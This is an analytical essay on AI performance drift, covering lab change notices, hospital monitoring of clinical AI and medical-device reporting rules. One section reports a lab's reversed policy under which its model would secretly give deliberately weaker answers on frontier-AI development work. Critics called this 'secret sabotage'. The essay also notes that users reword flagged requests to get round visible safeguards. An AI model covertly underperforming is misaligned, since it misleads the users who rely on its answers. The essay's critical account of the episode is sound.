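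Google gave more warning the next month. According to *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, a service that republishes companies' release notes, Google announced on 2 November that requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro would go to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December, at the newer model's prices. In September it had told customers that the 2.5 models were not deprecated. Google is giving two weeks' notice for Gemini 4 Argon, which it released on 13 October as its most capable model. From 15 December, requests to Argon will go to Gemini 4 Carbon. Google warns that Carbon can do more reasoning, and so cost more and respond more slowly.

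If a clinic has no engineer on call, redirecting its tool to a newer model may be better than letting the tool stop working. But a model that is better on average can be worse at one customer's task. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a discussion on Google's developer forum that began in 2025, one customer reported that a newer Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on benchmarks but left legal facts out of summaries. Another had requested the preview dated 25 March, received answers from the one dated 6 May, and spent hours looking for a mistake in their own code. Each response included the name of the model that produced it, so a firm's software can catch this kind of switch by comparing that name with the one it requested.

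Google doesn't redirect requests for retired models everywhere. On its cloud platform, they typically return an error, according to Google's *Model versions*. Google can evidently offer either behaviour, and the error is better for a firm that cares more about keeping its tool stable than about avoiding interruptions.

### Changelogs and status pages

Some changelog entries give customers enough information to act on. On 25 September 2026, three days after the release of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI reported in its *Changelog* that it had fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded both models' understanding of images. It advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations and retry any affected work. If the triage tool also read photographs of rashes, the firm would know that the entry applied to it and what to do next. But OpenAI didn't state how much accuracy customers had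 lost, and it announced the bug only after fixing it. Both model names stayed the same throughout, so customers couldn't avoid the bug by requesting a model by name.

OpenAI's platform included a tool for rerunning evaluations, but OpenAI scheduled the tool to close on 30 November 2026 and now directs customers to another product, Promptfoo.

Status pages report problems while they are still happening. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) went up at 11:02 a.m. on 27 October. Eight minutes later, it named the model in its title, classed the problem as "degraded performance" and listed three affected parts of the API: Chat Completions and Responses, which handle requests one at a time, and Batch, which handles large jobs. OpenAI added that it was investigating "a potential issue" and would share details as it learned them.

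With that information, the firm could postpone its large jobs, run its own test messages and ask nurses to read the urgent queue themselves. But it would not know whether "degraded" meant slow answers or failed requests, which would be a nuisance for a triage tool, or wrong answers, which could leave someone with chest pain waiting until the next day. The notice didn't include a start time, so the firm couldn't tell which of the morning's messages to check again. OpenAI also gave no cause, no estimate of how many requests the problem affected and no advice.

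The company may not have known most of this eight minutes in, but an early notice with little in it is more useful to a clinic than a full one a week later. The start time and the kind of fault matter most, and a lab can add them as soon as it finds them. A status page's summary figures can't supply these details. OpenAI's are averages across all models, customer tiers and types of error, and they measure availability, so a wrong answer that arrives on time counts as available.

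### Users of the consumer apps

People who use a model through an app such as ChatGPT have less control over changes than API customers. The lab writes the system instructions and chooses the defaults, and users can't stay on one version for years. For example, OpenAI announced in its *Model release notes* on 28 May 2026 that o3, an older reasoning model, would leave ChatGPT 90 days later, on 26 August. API customers got six months' notice and could keep it until 11 December. GPT-4.5 left the app after only 30 days' notice. By then, ChatGPT offered both models only to paying users who looked for them in the settings.

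Besides retiring models on set dates, OpenAI changes the model behind the ChatGPT app's default option. It offers the current ChatGPT model to API customers under the alias `chat-latest`, and its changelog lists new versions on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. In these entries, OpenAI recommends other models for production use but does not describe how the answers differ. A doctor who found ChatGPT worse at summarising discharge letters in the second week of October could learn from the changelog that the model had changed, but not whether the change explained the problem. Most users of the app would never think to look in a changelog for software developers. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 also reached them as a change to a product they were already using.

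### Claude Fable 5 and the hidden safeguards

In June 2026 Anthropic told the public that Claude Fable 5 would sometimes give deliberately weaker answers, but it planned not to tell the users who received them. Claude Fable 5 was the first model in Mythos, the company's most capable class, to be released to the general public. It came out on 9 June with a 319-page system card, a document in which a lab reports a model's abilities, risks and safeguards.

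*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes at length a paragraph from Anthropic about requests for help with frontier model development, meaning work on the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them. Using Claude to develop competing models already broke Anthropic's terms of service, and the company wanted to avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". When its safeguards flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, they visibly handed it to a less capable model. For requests about frontier model development, Fable 5 would answer the request itself, but less effectively, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user".

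Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the passage quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. If every organisation sent the same number of requests, about 30% of the requests from those few would have received weakened answers. The true share was probably lower, because organisations that build AI models probably send far more requests than average. The effect on a few customers could still be large despite the small share of total traffic, as with the one failing hospital among the sepsis vendor's 200.

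Objections came within hours, and many were about the secrecy. Ready, who had trained small models for his own travel app, argued that a developer who got a bad answer could no longer tell whether the model was confused, the problem had no solution or a hidden restriction had taken effect. He also thought the boundary was unclear, because ordinary software companies now train and adapt models for their products. Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, described the policy as "secret sabotage". The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026) recounts that the research firm SemiAnalysis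 reported the model was degrading its work on running AI models efficiently. With no visible sign, it would have been hard for the firm to show that the safeguard was responsible, or for anyone else to rule it out.

Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, and that this would increase the imbalance of power.

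Anthropic reversed the policy within about two days but kept the restriction. It would now visibly send flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and give API customers a reason for each refusal. The company apologised, saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Willison (2026) welcomed the disclosure in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* but wanted Anthropic to drop this kind of refusal. Mowshowitz considered the restriction legitimate and the secrecy a serious mistake.

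In a statement that Willison reproduces, the company also explained why it had hidden the safeguards. Users who see that a request has triggered a safeguard can reword the request until the warning disappears, so a visible safeguard has to recognise many rewordings and takes time to build. A hidden safeguard doesn't give users this feedback, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly, release the model sooner and flag very few innocent requests. The company told Goldman that making the safeguards visible might lead to more false positives while it refined the system.

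That is a real drawback, but a mistaken flag can harm a developer more when the safeguard is hidden. With a visible safeguard, the developer knows that an older model answered, and can rephrase the question, complain or use another supplier. A developer who doesn't know about the switch may ship the bad code. A few hidden errors can do more harm than a larger number of visible ones, particularly when the customer has no reason to check.

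Fable 5 had the safeguards from its first day and its performance didn't decline, so the episode wasn't performance drift in the strict sense. Anthropic had also disclosed the policy itself. The episode is still good evidence about notice. Voluntary disclosure worked in that critics found the paragraph and forced a change before the end of the week, but they could do so only because Anthropic had written it. Users also couldn't tell from the general announcement whether the safeguard had acted on a particular request. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026), dated 11 June, opens with a changelog that records the policy change. Anthropic kept some of its discussion of the earlier safeguards, with a note that they belonged to a previous version.

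### Should labs have to announce every change that affects quality?

The law could require labs to announce such changes. The strongest reason to do so is that announcing a change takes a lab less work than finding it takes customers. A lab knows when it replaces a model, lowers a default or tightens a safeguard, and can announce it in a paragraph. Without an announcement, each customer may have to find the change separately, and some will spend hours searching their own code, as the Gemini customer did.

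Other safeguards depend on notice. The firm with the triage tool might have promised the FDA, in a predetermined change control plan, to test every new version before release. It can't keep that promise if the lab changes the model without telling the firm. A duty to announce changes would also discourage some of them. A lab that wanted to save money by making a model reason less would have to weigh the savings against customers' reactions.

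The first difficulty with requiring labs to announce every change is that a lab may adjust its serving software many times a week, and most adjustments make no difference that a customer could notice. If the triage firm received 40 notices a month, it would soon stop reading them and might miss the one that mattered. The lab also doesn't always know which changes affect quality, since a change that leaves its own test results the same can still harm one customer's unusual task. A workable duty would need a threshold. For example, a lab might run a fixed set of tests before and after each change and announce any fall in the score of more than two percentage points. It would also announce every time it replaced one model with another, whatever the tests showed, because it always knows when it has done so.

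Security is another reason for labs to resist disclosure, since announcing exactly what a new safeguard blocks gives a head start to people who want to get round it. Anthropic's reversal weakens this objection without removing it, because a lab can tell users that a safeguard has acted without publishing how it works. The company found a way to tell users each time a safeguard acted, and already did so for cybersecurity and biology, where misuse could be far more dangerous.

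A lab that finds its model giving dangerous advice should be able to fix the model the same day, without a notice period. OpenAI's retirement policy already makes an exception of this kind. The law could require advance notice of planned changes and prompt notice after urgent ones.

The more serious limitation is that a lab can announce only the changes it knows about. OpenAI could not have warned anyone about the image bug in GPT-6 Sol before somebody found it. A duty to announce works well for deliberate changes, but it covers accidental ones badly unless the lab also has a duty to look for declines, as the sepsis vendor does.

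### What the law requires now

No law in force in the United States or the European Union appears to require a lab to tell business customers about every change that lowers a model's quality. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, comes closest in the US. It requires developers of frontier models to publish a report when they release a new model or substantially modify an existing one. The report covers topics such as intended uses and restrictions. A lower default setting or a fault in the serving software would probably not count as a substantial modification. General rules against deceptive business practices might apply to a lab that misled customers about a change, but they set no deadline for notifying customers.

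The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep documentation up to date for companies that build on them, so that those companies understand what the models can and can't do. This duty doesn't require the lab to alert the triage firm, and it sets no threshold for a loss of quality.

EU consumers have a clearer right to be told about changes. The Digital Content Directive of 2019, which member states have written into national law, requires a trader to inform consumers when it modifies a digital service beyond what is needed to keep it in line with the contract. If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the trader must give notice reasonably in advance, and the consumer may end the contract. A ChatGPT subscriber in Spain could invoke this after a bad update, but OpenAI could reply that a small loss of accuracy is minor, or that an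 unintended bug isn't a modification.

The directive protects only consumers, so the triage firm can't invoke it. The labs' policies favour API customers over app users, while European law on notice favours app users. A business that wants to hear about changes in quality has to rely on what the lab chooses to publish and what the business can negotiate in its contract.

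## The case for the deployer: how hospitals monitor AI

Hospitals that can't count on notice from an AI vendor can still measure the system's results themselves. They can do this better than most customers because the evidence that a system has gone wrong ends up in their own records. When a sepsis alert misses a patient, the hospital holds the blood cultures, prescriptions and final diagnosis. The vendor would need a contract, a data feed and privacy safeguards to see any of them. The hospital also knows which patients its staff treated because of an alert, which helps it tell prevented cases from false alarms.

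Hospitals also decide how to act on a prediction, which determines how much harm a wrong one does. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) describes software that predicted which patients would miss appointments and double-booked their slots. If both patients came, each had less time with the clinician. The health system chose instead to offer likely absentees flexible times, telehealth visits and help with transport and childcare. Under that policy, a wrong prediction means the health system offers help to a patient who didn't need it. The developer can't tell how much a loss of accuracy matters without knowing which policy the hospital has chosen.

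The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, applied similar reasoning when it urged regulators to concentrate on operators, the organisations that deploy algorithms, because "operators make the most important decisions about how their algorithms impact society". NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, quoted this argument in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024). It agreed that context matters but wanted to hold developers and deployers accountable together. Developers would tell deployers about a system's intended uses, and deployers would report back on its actual effects.

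Some AI tools have no outside developer to monitor them. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals. Of those with predictive AI, 55% used models they had developed themselves. The researchers think that "self-developed" mostly means a commercial model that the hospital has modified, for example by writing its own prompts. In that case, only the hospital knows when a prompt changes. About 53% of hospitals used AI for scheduling, and the same share used it for billing. US device law generally doesn't cover such administrative tools, so it doesn't require their suppliers to monitor them.

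The same survey found that hospitals with AI used it for an average of nine tasks out of a list of 16. One tool's output can become another's input. Suppose a hospital introduces ambient documentation, which drafts clinical notes from recordings of consultations, and an older risk model reads those notes. The style of the notes changes suddenly, and the risk model's accuracy may change too. Neither vendor has changed its product, and each may be unaware that the hospital uses the other's.

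Hospitals can also act faster than vendors. If a hospital treats 400 cases of sepsis a year and the alert's sensitivity falls from 80% to 65%, the alert misses 60 more patients a year. If the vendor needs 12 weeks to retrain, test and release a new model, the alert misses about 14 of those patients in the meantime. The hospital can lower the threshold, add manual checks or switch off the alert the day it detects the drop.

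### A monitoring programme step by step

*Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a handbook for academic medical centres, divides the work into stages that begin before a tool reaches patients. The following example uses invented numbers to show how a large hospital could apply these stages to the sepsis alert.

The hospital starts with an inventory that records each AI tool's supplier, version, alert threshold, wards and data sources. When the laboratory replaces a blood analyser, the inventory shows which tools use that analyser's results. Many hospitals have no such list. Black Book Research, a market research firm, surveyed 182 hospital leaders in autumn 2025. According to HIT Consultant, only 29% of hospitals had AI policies in force that covered an inventory, and 37% only partly tracked data inputs and model versions.

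The next step is local validation, a test on the hospital's own past patients. The handbook's cautionary example is Epic's sepsis model, which performed much worse at Michigan Medicine than Epic had reported. Suppose the hospital runs the alert on last year's 20,000 admissions, including 400 cases of sepsis. The vendor advertised a sensitivity of 80%, but the alert finds only 288 cases, or 72%. A lower threshold would find 320 cases but add 600 false alerts a year, about 12 a week, and only the hospital can judge whether its nurses have time for them.

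In a silent trial, the alert runs on current patients without showing its scores to staff. The trial exposes practical problems that tests on old records can miss, such as blood results that reach the software an hour late. It also gives the hospital its cleanest measurement of accuracy, because the scores don't affect treatment. Once staff act on the scores, measured accuracy will probably fall, because treatment can prevent the events the alert predicts. The hospital should therefore take a second baseline from the first months of live use, so that it doesn't mistake this fall for drift.

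For language models, the handbook adds an exercise in which clinical experts try to provoke harmful outputs, such as invented medical facts or another patient's data.

Before launch, the hospital also names an owner for the alert, though hospitals usually divide this responsibility among several groups. In a 2024 survey by ASTP/ONC, the US health department's technology office, 74% of hospitals with predictive AI said more than one body was accountable for evaluating it. About 66% named a dedicated committee, 60% department heads and 41% IT staff. The office compares this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check financial models. That arrangement works if each group has a separate task. But a third of the hospitals in the Black Book survey said it was unclear whether IT, quality or compliance staff owned AI governance. If three groups receive the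 sepsis report and each assumes another has read it, the hospital has the "responsibility vacuum" that interviewees described to Owens and colleagues.

The owner then needs measures and a schedule. The table adapts the handbook's suggestions to the sepsis alert.

| Measure | What a change could mean | Who reads it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in each group of patients | The alert has become worse at finding sepsis in older people | Data scientists | Monthly |
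| Calibration | Half the patients with a predicted risk of 30% now develop sepsis | Data scientists | Quarterly |
| Share of alerts that staff override | Nurses distrust the alert, or it reaches them at a bad moment | Department head | Weekly or monthly |
| Number of alerts per hour of work | Staff have too many alerts to consider each one | Clinical informatics team | Weekly |
| Deaths from sepsis | The alert isn't helping patients, whatever its accuracy | Quality officer | Quarterly or yearly |

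According to the handbook, the most common failure is to monitor only technical measures. An alert can keep its sensitivity of 80% while nurses, tired of false alarms, stop responding to it. The handbook also recommends collecting accounts from staff, since accuracy figures won't necessarily show that nurses are ignoring an alert.

Each measure needs a threshold for action, which is hard to set because results vary by chance. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) cites a COVID-19 diagnostic tool that hospital staff might have judged to be working or failing depending on the month. Its AUC averaged about 0.70 over 19 weeks but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 across the four quarters of that period. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than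 guessing.

Suppose the hospital, with about 100 cases of sepsis a quarter, investigates whenever the alert finds fewer than 75 of them. If the true sensitivity is still 80%, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 9% of quarters, or roughly once in three years. If sensitivity has fallen to 65%, the rule will catch the decline in about 98% of quarters. A higher threshold would catch smaller declines but cause more unnecessary investigations.

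### Who may switch the tool off

An investigation protects patients only if the investigators have the power to act. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports a talk by Marcus Schabacker, who heads ECRI, a patient-safety non-profit with an FDA contract to help evaluate AI devices in use. He urged hospitals to settle "who has the authority" before they introduce a tool. The article separates three decisions: overriding the tool immediately, suspending it across a unit and bringing it back into use.

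A hospital could give these decisions to different people. Any clinician might override an alert for one patient, and the nurse in charge might suspend the alert for the ward, even at night. Only the committee would restart it, after a test. Stopping the alert should be easier than restarting it because the committee can correct an unnecessary suspension the next day, whereas an early restart could put patients at risk again without anyone noticing.

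Suspending an alert can also harm patients. If the alert finds 65 of every 100 cases and nurses without it find only 50, the hospital would do better to keep it on and add checks. The hospital can get the second figure from the silent trial, which records how many cases staff find when they can't see the scores. Switching the alert off is more clearly right when a data fault has made the scores meaningless or when false alarms are drawing nurses away from other patients.

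The handbook recommends setting criteria at launch for permanently removing a tool. Otherwise, a committee that has spent a year promoting the tool may repeatedly find reasons to keep it for another quarter.

Schabacker also doubted that a clinician's review of each output is an adequate safeguard. A hospital can require a doctor to look at every X-ray that an AI system reads, but if the doctor only glances at each one, the hospital doesn't know how often the doctor catches a serious mistake. It could find out by adding X-rays with known AI errors to the queue and counting how many errors the doctors correct.

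### Programmes in use

Descriptions of monitoring are easier to find than data from it. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a 2026 review, found that 16 of 19 governance frameworks called for maintenance and monitoring. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) described the evidence on particular methods as sparse.

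*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes Scout, a language-model tool that searches and summarises patient records. A health system let its clinicians write their own prompt-based tasks for Scout and logged their use. Staff ran 752 different tasks a total of 15,322 times. Only two tasks completed the central review for use across the organisation.

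Central reviewers could never have tested all 752 tasks in advance. The paper therefore recommends reviewing each task in proportion to how widely it will be used, so that a prompt for one clinic gets less scrutiny than one for every ward. It also recommends giving staff a way to report errors on the spot. If a clinician later finds that a task leaves out drug allergies, the log should help the hospital trace earlier uses. But the log records what the tool produced, so somebody still has to notice the first omission, and a clinician who trusts a fluent summary may not check it against the full record. The study followed the tool for only 29 days after system-wide launch, which is too short to test whether this approach catches a gradual decline.

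*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a programme for checking an AI agent built into an electronic health record system. The programme combines controlled experiments, scoring against a rubric, live feedback from clinicians, technical monitoring and cost tracking. The paper presents this as evidence that continuous monitoring through several channels is feasible.

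It also criticises how organisations have assessed AI scribes, the tools that draft notes from consultations. One monitoring playbook, which covered 20 clinicians and 8,527 consultations, tracked documentation time and burnout but not the accuracy or completeness of the notes. If a scribe gradually became worse at recording drug doses, a programme like that could still report success because doctors were finishing earlier.

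### What the rules require of hospitals

The Joint Commission, a non-profit that accredits hospitals, published the main US guidance on monitoring in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group. They call it an initial, high-level document, and it is voluntary (Fenwick, *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*).

Fierce Healthcare reports in *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI* that the two organisations advise hospitals to name the people responsible for monitoring, test tools regularly and scale the effort to the risk and the setting. Hospitals may build their own monitoring system or pay someone else, such as their electronic records supplier, to do the work. The law firm Hooper Lundy adds that hospitals should ask before buying a tool whether the vendor is willing to refine it after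 installation.

In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a certification programme, which is also voluntary. It is open to critical access hospitals, which are small, mostly remote and have no more than about 25 beds, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. In July, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), the largest health system in New Jersey, became the first system to earn the certificate. The guidance could gain more force if the Joint Commission required it for accreditation, which many hospitals rely on to qualify for Medicare payments.

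A binding 2024 US rule on discrimination in health care covers part of the problem. According to the handbook, it requires health systems to identify and reduce discrimination in their use of clinical decision support. A hospital might breach the rule if it ignored a sepsis alert that had become worse for Black patients, but an alert that had become equally worse for everyone would raise no issue of discrimination.

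Hospitals also need information from vendors to interpret what they measure. A federal rule finalised in December 2023 required vendors of certified record systems to disclose, from January 2025, how they had developed and tested the predictive models they supplied and how they monitored the models' validity over time. In December 2025 the health department's technology office proposed removing this requirement. A hospital that wants the information for as long as it uses a model would be safer asking for it in the contract.

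Radiology departments can compare their results with other sites through Assess-AI, a registry run by the American College of Radiology. Participation is voluntary.

British hospitals have a stronger duty. The NHS's *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies* tells organisations that adopt AI to monitor it continuously for drift. It labels this guidance legally required and refers hospitals in England and Wales to DCB0160, a mandatory safety standard for organisations that deploy health IT. When a developer updates a product, the hospital has to assess the effect and should report any problem internally, to the developer and to the medicines regulator's Yellow Card system.

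The developer keeps its legal duty to monitor the device after sale, and the hospital has to help. The guidance also warns hospitals not to assume that developers will bear all the liability for harm, because the law on this is unsettled. The guidance sets no measure, frequency or threshold for monitoring, so a hospital that checks its sepsis alert once a year and one that checks it every week could both claim to follow it.

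### How many hospitals monitor their AI

The national US figures on monitoring come from surveys in 2023 and 2024, so they are already dated. Nong and colleagues published the first set in *Health Affairs* in 2025, using responses from 2,425 hospitals to the American Hospital Association's survey of March to August 2023, which had a 58% response rate. Of the hospitals with predictive models, 61% had evaluated accuracy on their own patients and 44% had evaluated bias, according to the University of Minnesota. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that local testing was more common at hospitals that built their own models, had higher profit margins or belonged to a health system.

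The 2024 survey added a question about monitoring after launch. About 51% of hospitals responded, and ASTP/ONC reports the results for respondents that used predictive AI.

| Check | All or most models | Some or few models | Respondent didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% |

Adding the first two columns gives the most favourable figure, with 79% of hospitals monitoring at least some models (the parts don't quite add up because of rounding). *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that only 58.1% monitored after launch, but that appears to be the share monitoring all or most of their models. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, studied a wider group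 that included hospitals whose models ran outside the record system. They found that 53% monitored most or all models, while 33% did none of the three checks consistently.

Even the 53% figure may overstate how many hospitals monitor their models. Chief executives were supposed to pass the survey to the person who knew most about health IT, yet 18% of these respondents didn't know whether their hospital monitored its models. The question also covered "evaluation or monitoring" without a minimum standard, so a hospital could answer yes whether it measured sensitivity every month or reviewed a model once, six months after launch.

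The blog post *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use, none of which reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the tool after launch. The post doesn't name the review, so the claim is difficult to check. A study of a model's accuracy can also leave out the hospital's oversight committee. The finding is therefore weak evidence about how many hospitals lack oversight.

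In a 2025 survey of health system finance chiefs, 70% said their organisations had some form of AI governance, up from 41% a year earlier, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*. Only half said they had enough resources to implement AI tools.

Richwine and colleagues found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share in 2024. The published monitoring figures, however, cover predictive models, which produce a score that a hospital can compare with a diagnosis. Generative AI writes text such as discharge summaries, which have no single correct version to check against, so a hospital with a good monitoring programme for its sepsis alert may have no equivalent for its AI scribe.

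Hospitals that check their predictive models most thoroughly may have been slower to adopt generative AI. Everson and colleagues found that 40% of hospitals that consistently did all three checks used generative AI in 2024, compared with 61% of those that did only one. But only 28% of hospitals that did none used it, so weak evaluation doesn't by itself predict early adoption.

### Small and rural hospitals

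The main objection to making deployers responsible is that many hospitals can't do the monitoring. The American Hospital Association has used this objection to argue that manufacturers should monitor their devices. Yet its *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) says that accuracy drift needs structured oversight and that hospitals should set up multidisciplinary teams early.

Money is part of the problem. In the Black Book survey, small hospitals devoted a median of 2.3% of their 2026 IT quality or safety budgets to AI governance and safety, and large health systems 6.8%, according to Advisory Board (2025). The gap in dollars is far wider. If a small hospital's budget were $500,000 and a large system's $10 million, the small hospital would have $11,500, too little to pay a part-time data analyst, and the large system would have $680,000. Eighty percent of all respondents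 also said it was difficult to verify vendors' claims without formal governance, so the hospitals with the least money may depend most on what vendors tell them.

More money wouldn't give a small hospital more patients. If it treated 10 cases of sepsis a quarter and used the large hospital's rule of investigating when the alert finds fewer than 75% of them, it would have about a one-in-three chance each quarter of starting a needless investigation when the true sensitivity was 80%. If sensitivity fell to 65%, it would still have about a one-in-four chance each quarter of missing the decline. Waiting for 100 cases would take two and a half years.

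The objection applies mainly to independent hospitals that use predictive AI. About 69% of US hospitals belong to a multi-hospital system, where a central team can monitor tools for every site and pool their cases. The other 31% are independent, and only 37% of those used predictive AI in 2024, or about 12% of all hospitals. That share may have grown since. Richwine and colleagues found that critical access hospitals were less likely than others to have predictive AI in 2025, after allowing for other differences, but about as likely to have generative AI.

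When the hospitals in a system pool their monitoring, a central team that looks only at the average could miss a decline at the smallest site, just as a vendor would. But the team has an advantage over the vendor because it can phone the site and ask whether the laboratory has a new analyser.

Automation could make checking cheaper. In *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring* (Hall, 2026), Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, said that private radiology practices can monitor AI at scale. A language model extracts the findings from each radiologist's report and compares them with the AI system's output. Radiologists then re-read a sample of the cases where the two agree and a sample where they disagree. Kottler works for a company in this business, and she acknowledged that the automated comparison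 alone doesn't give a valid measure of sensitivity.

In a hypothetical radiology practice, the AI and the radiologists' reports disagree on 300 of 10,000 chest X-rays, or 3%. If that rate rose to 5% after a software update, the practice would have an early warning with almost no extra work for radiologists. Measuring sensitivity would be harder, because the AI and the radiologist may both have missed a collapsed lung among the 9,700 cases where they agree. If a second radiologist re-read 200 of those cases and found no missed collapsed lungs, there could still be as many as 144 among the 9,700, at the 95% confidence level. Agreement is also weaker evidence that the AI is accurate if radiologists see its answer before they write their reports, since some will repeat its mistakes.

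A small hospital could instead pay its record-system company to monitor the tools, as the Joint Commission and CHAI allow. This is probably the cheapest option, because the company already holds the data and can use the same software for every customer. But 80% of hospitals with predictive AI in 2024 used models from their record-system company, so many would be paying a supplier to look for faults in its own product. The hospital would still be formally responsible for monitoring, but the developer would do it.

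Other duties don't require many patients or a data scientist. A hospital with 20 beds can keep a list of its AI tools, name the person who may switch each one off at night, and practise working without them. If a nurse finds a septic patient the alert missed, the hospital can report the case to the vendor, which may have heard of similar cases elsewhere.

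## The case for the regulator or an independent body

When a hospital tells a vendor that its sepsis alert missed a patient, the vendor decides whether to tell its other customers, and the hospital can't make it publish anything. A regulator can order the vendor to report its results. The regulator can then combine them with other companies' results and publish them even if the vendor objects.

Compulsory reporting would also protect honest vendors. Suppose three companies sell sepsis alerts, and each alert has lost five percentage points of sensitivity. If only one company measures and reports the loss, hospitals may switch to the other two, whose alerts are no better. Requiring all three to publish results measured in the same way would remove the honest company's disadvantage.

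A body with every company's results could also find causes of drift that no single company would. Suppose a scanner maker changes how its machines sharpen images, and AI tools from four vendors each become two percentage points less sensitive on those machines. Each vendor might attribute such a small drop to chance. A body with data from all four could see that the drops began in the same week and on the same maker's scanners.

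Small hospitals would gain most from pooling data. A hospital that treats 10 cases of sepsis a quarter can't tell whether a sepsis alert's sensitivity is 80% or 75%, but 50 such hospitals together treat 500 cases. If a public body investigated whenever the alert found fewer than 385 of the 500, it would have about an 84% chance each quarter of catching a fall to 75%. If sensitivity were still 80%, the chance of a needless investigation would be about 4%.

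A public body could collect reports from others, measure performance itself, or set duties for developers and hospitals. Collecting reports is cheapest, but somebody has to notice the problem first. Measuring performance can reveal a decline that nobody has noticed, provided hospitals share their data. Setting duties leaves the measuring to developers and hospitals, so the public body would need inspectors and penalties more than patient records. A non-profit could collect reports and measure performance, but only a public authority can impose duties.

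### Who has to report a device problem

The FDA already collects reports of problems with medical devices and publishes them in a database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) traces the core reporting rules to a 1995 regulation.

| Who | What they must report | To whom | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again | FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection |
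| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and manufacturer | 30 days |
| Importer | Malfunctions | Manufacturer | 30 days |
| Hospital or nursing home | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital or nursing home | Serious injuries | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
| Individual clinicians and patients | Nothing, but they may report voluntarily | FDA | None |

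Hospitals have no duty to report malfunctions. If a hospital finds that an alert's sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 65% but can't connect the fall to a death or serious injury, these rules don't require it to report the finding.

The reporting system developed around hardware such as stents and hip implants. A broken implant involves an identifiable patient, date and part, but a slow decline in an AI system's performance does not. If a sepsis alert that used to miss 80 cases a year now misses 140, nobody can identify the 60 extra patients, because each of the 140 looks like the misses the vendor warned about from the start. Each report covers a single event, so it can't show a decline that is visible only in the total.

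Babic and colleagues argue that the category "malfunction" doesn't fit the typical failures of AI devices. Their examples include a device that is used on a new population, works worse for one racial group or gives very different results for similar patients.

The legal definition of a malfunction includes a failure to meet performance specifications, which include the claims on the label. If the label states a sensitivity of 80% and the vendor measures 65%, the device has probably malfunctioned. The vendor would have to report the malfunction if a recurrence was likely to cause death or serious injury, but a vendor that never measures sensitivity would have no such malfunction to report.

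### What reports and recalls have caught

Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to 823 AI devices, all cleared through the 510(k) route. Two products, a bioMérieux system that identifies microbes and a DarioHealth blood-sugar monitor, accounted for 594 of these reports, or 63%. They also attribute more than 98% of reports to fewer than five devices, but this doesn't match their own breakdown, in which the four largest product categories account for 82%.

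The database doesn't record how often people use each device, so the two products aren't necessarily worse than others. Babic and colleagues suggest that the two companies may be more diligent about reporting. In that case, a hospital that compared products by their number of reports would penalise the companies that followed the rules.

About 91% of the reports described malfunctions and two described deaths, although nothing in either of those two suggested that the device was to blame. Every report omitted the location of the event, and 32% omitted the date, compared with 22% for devices in general. An analyst would need places and dates to see whether errors cluster at one hospital or begin after an update.

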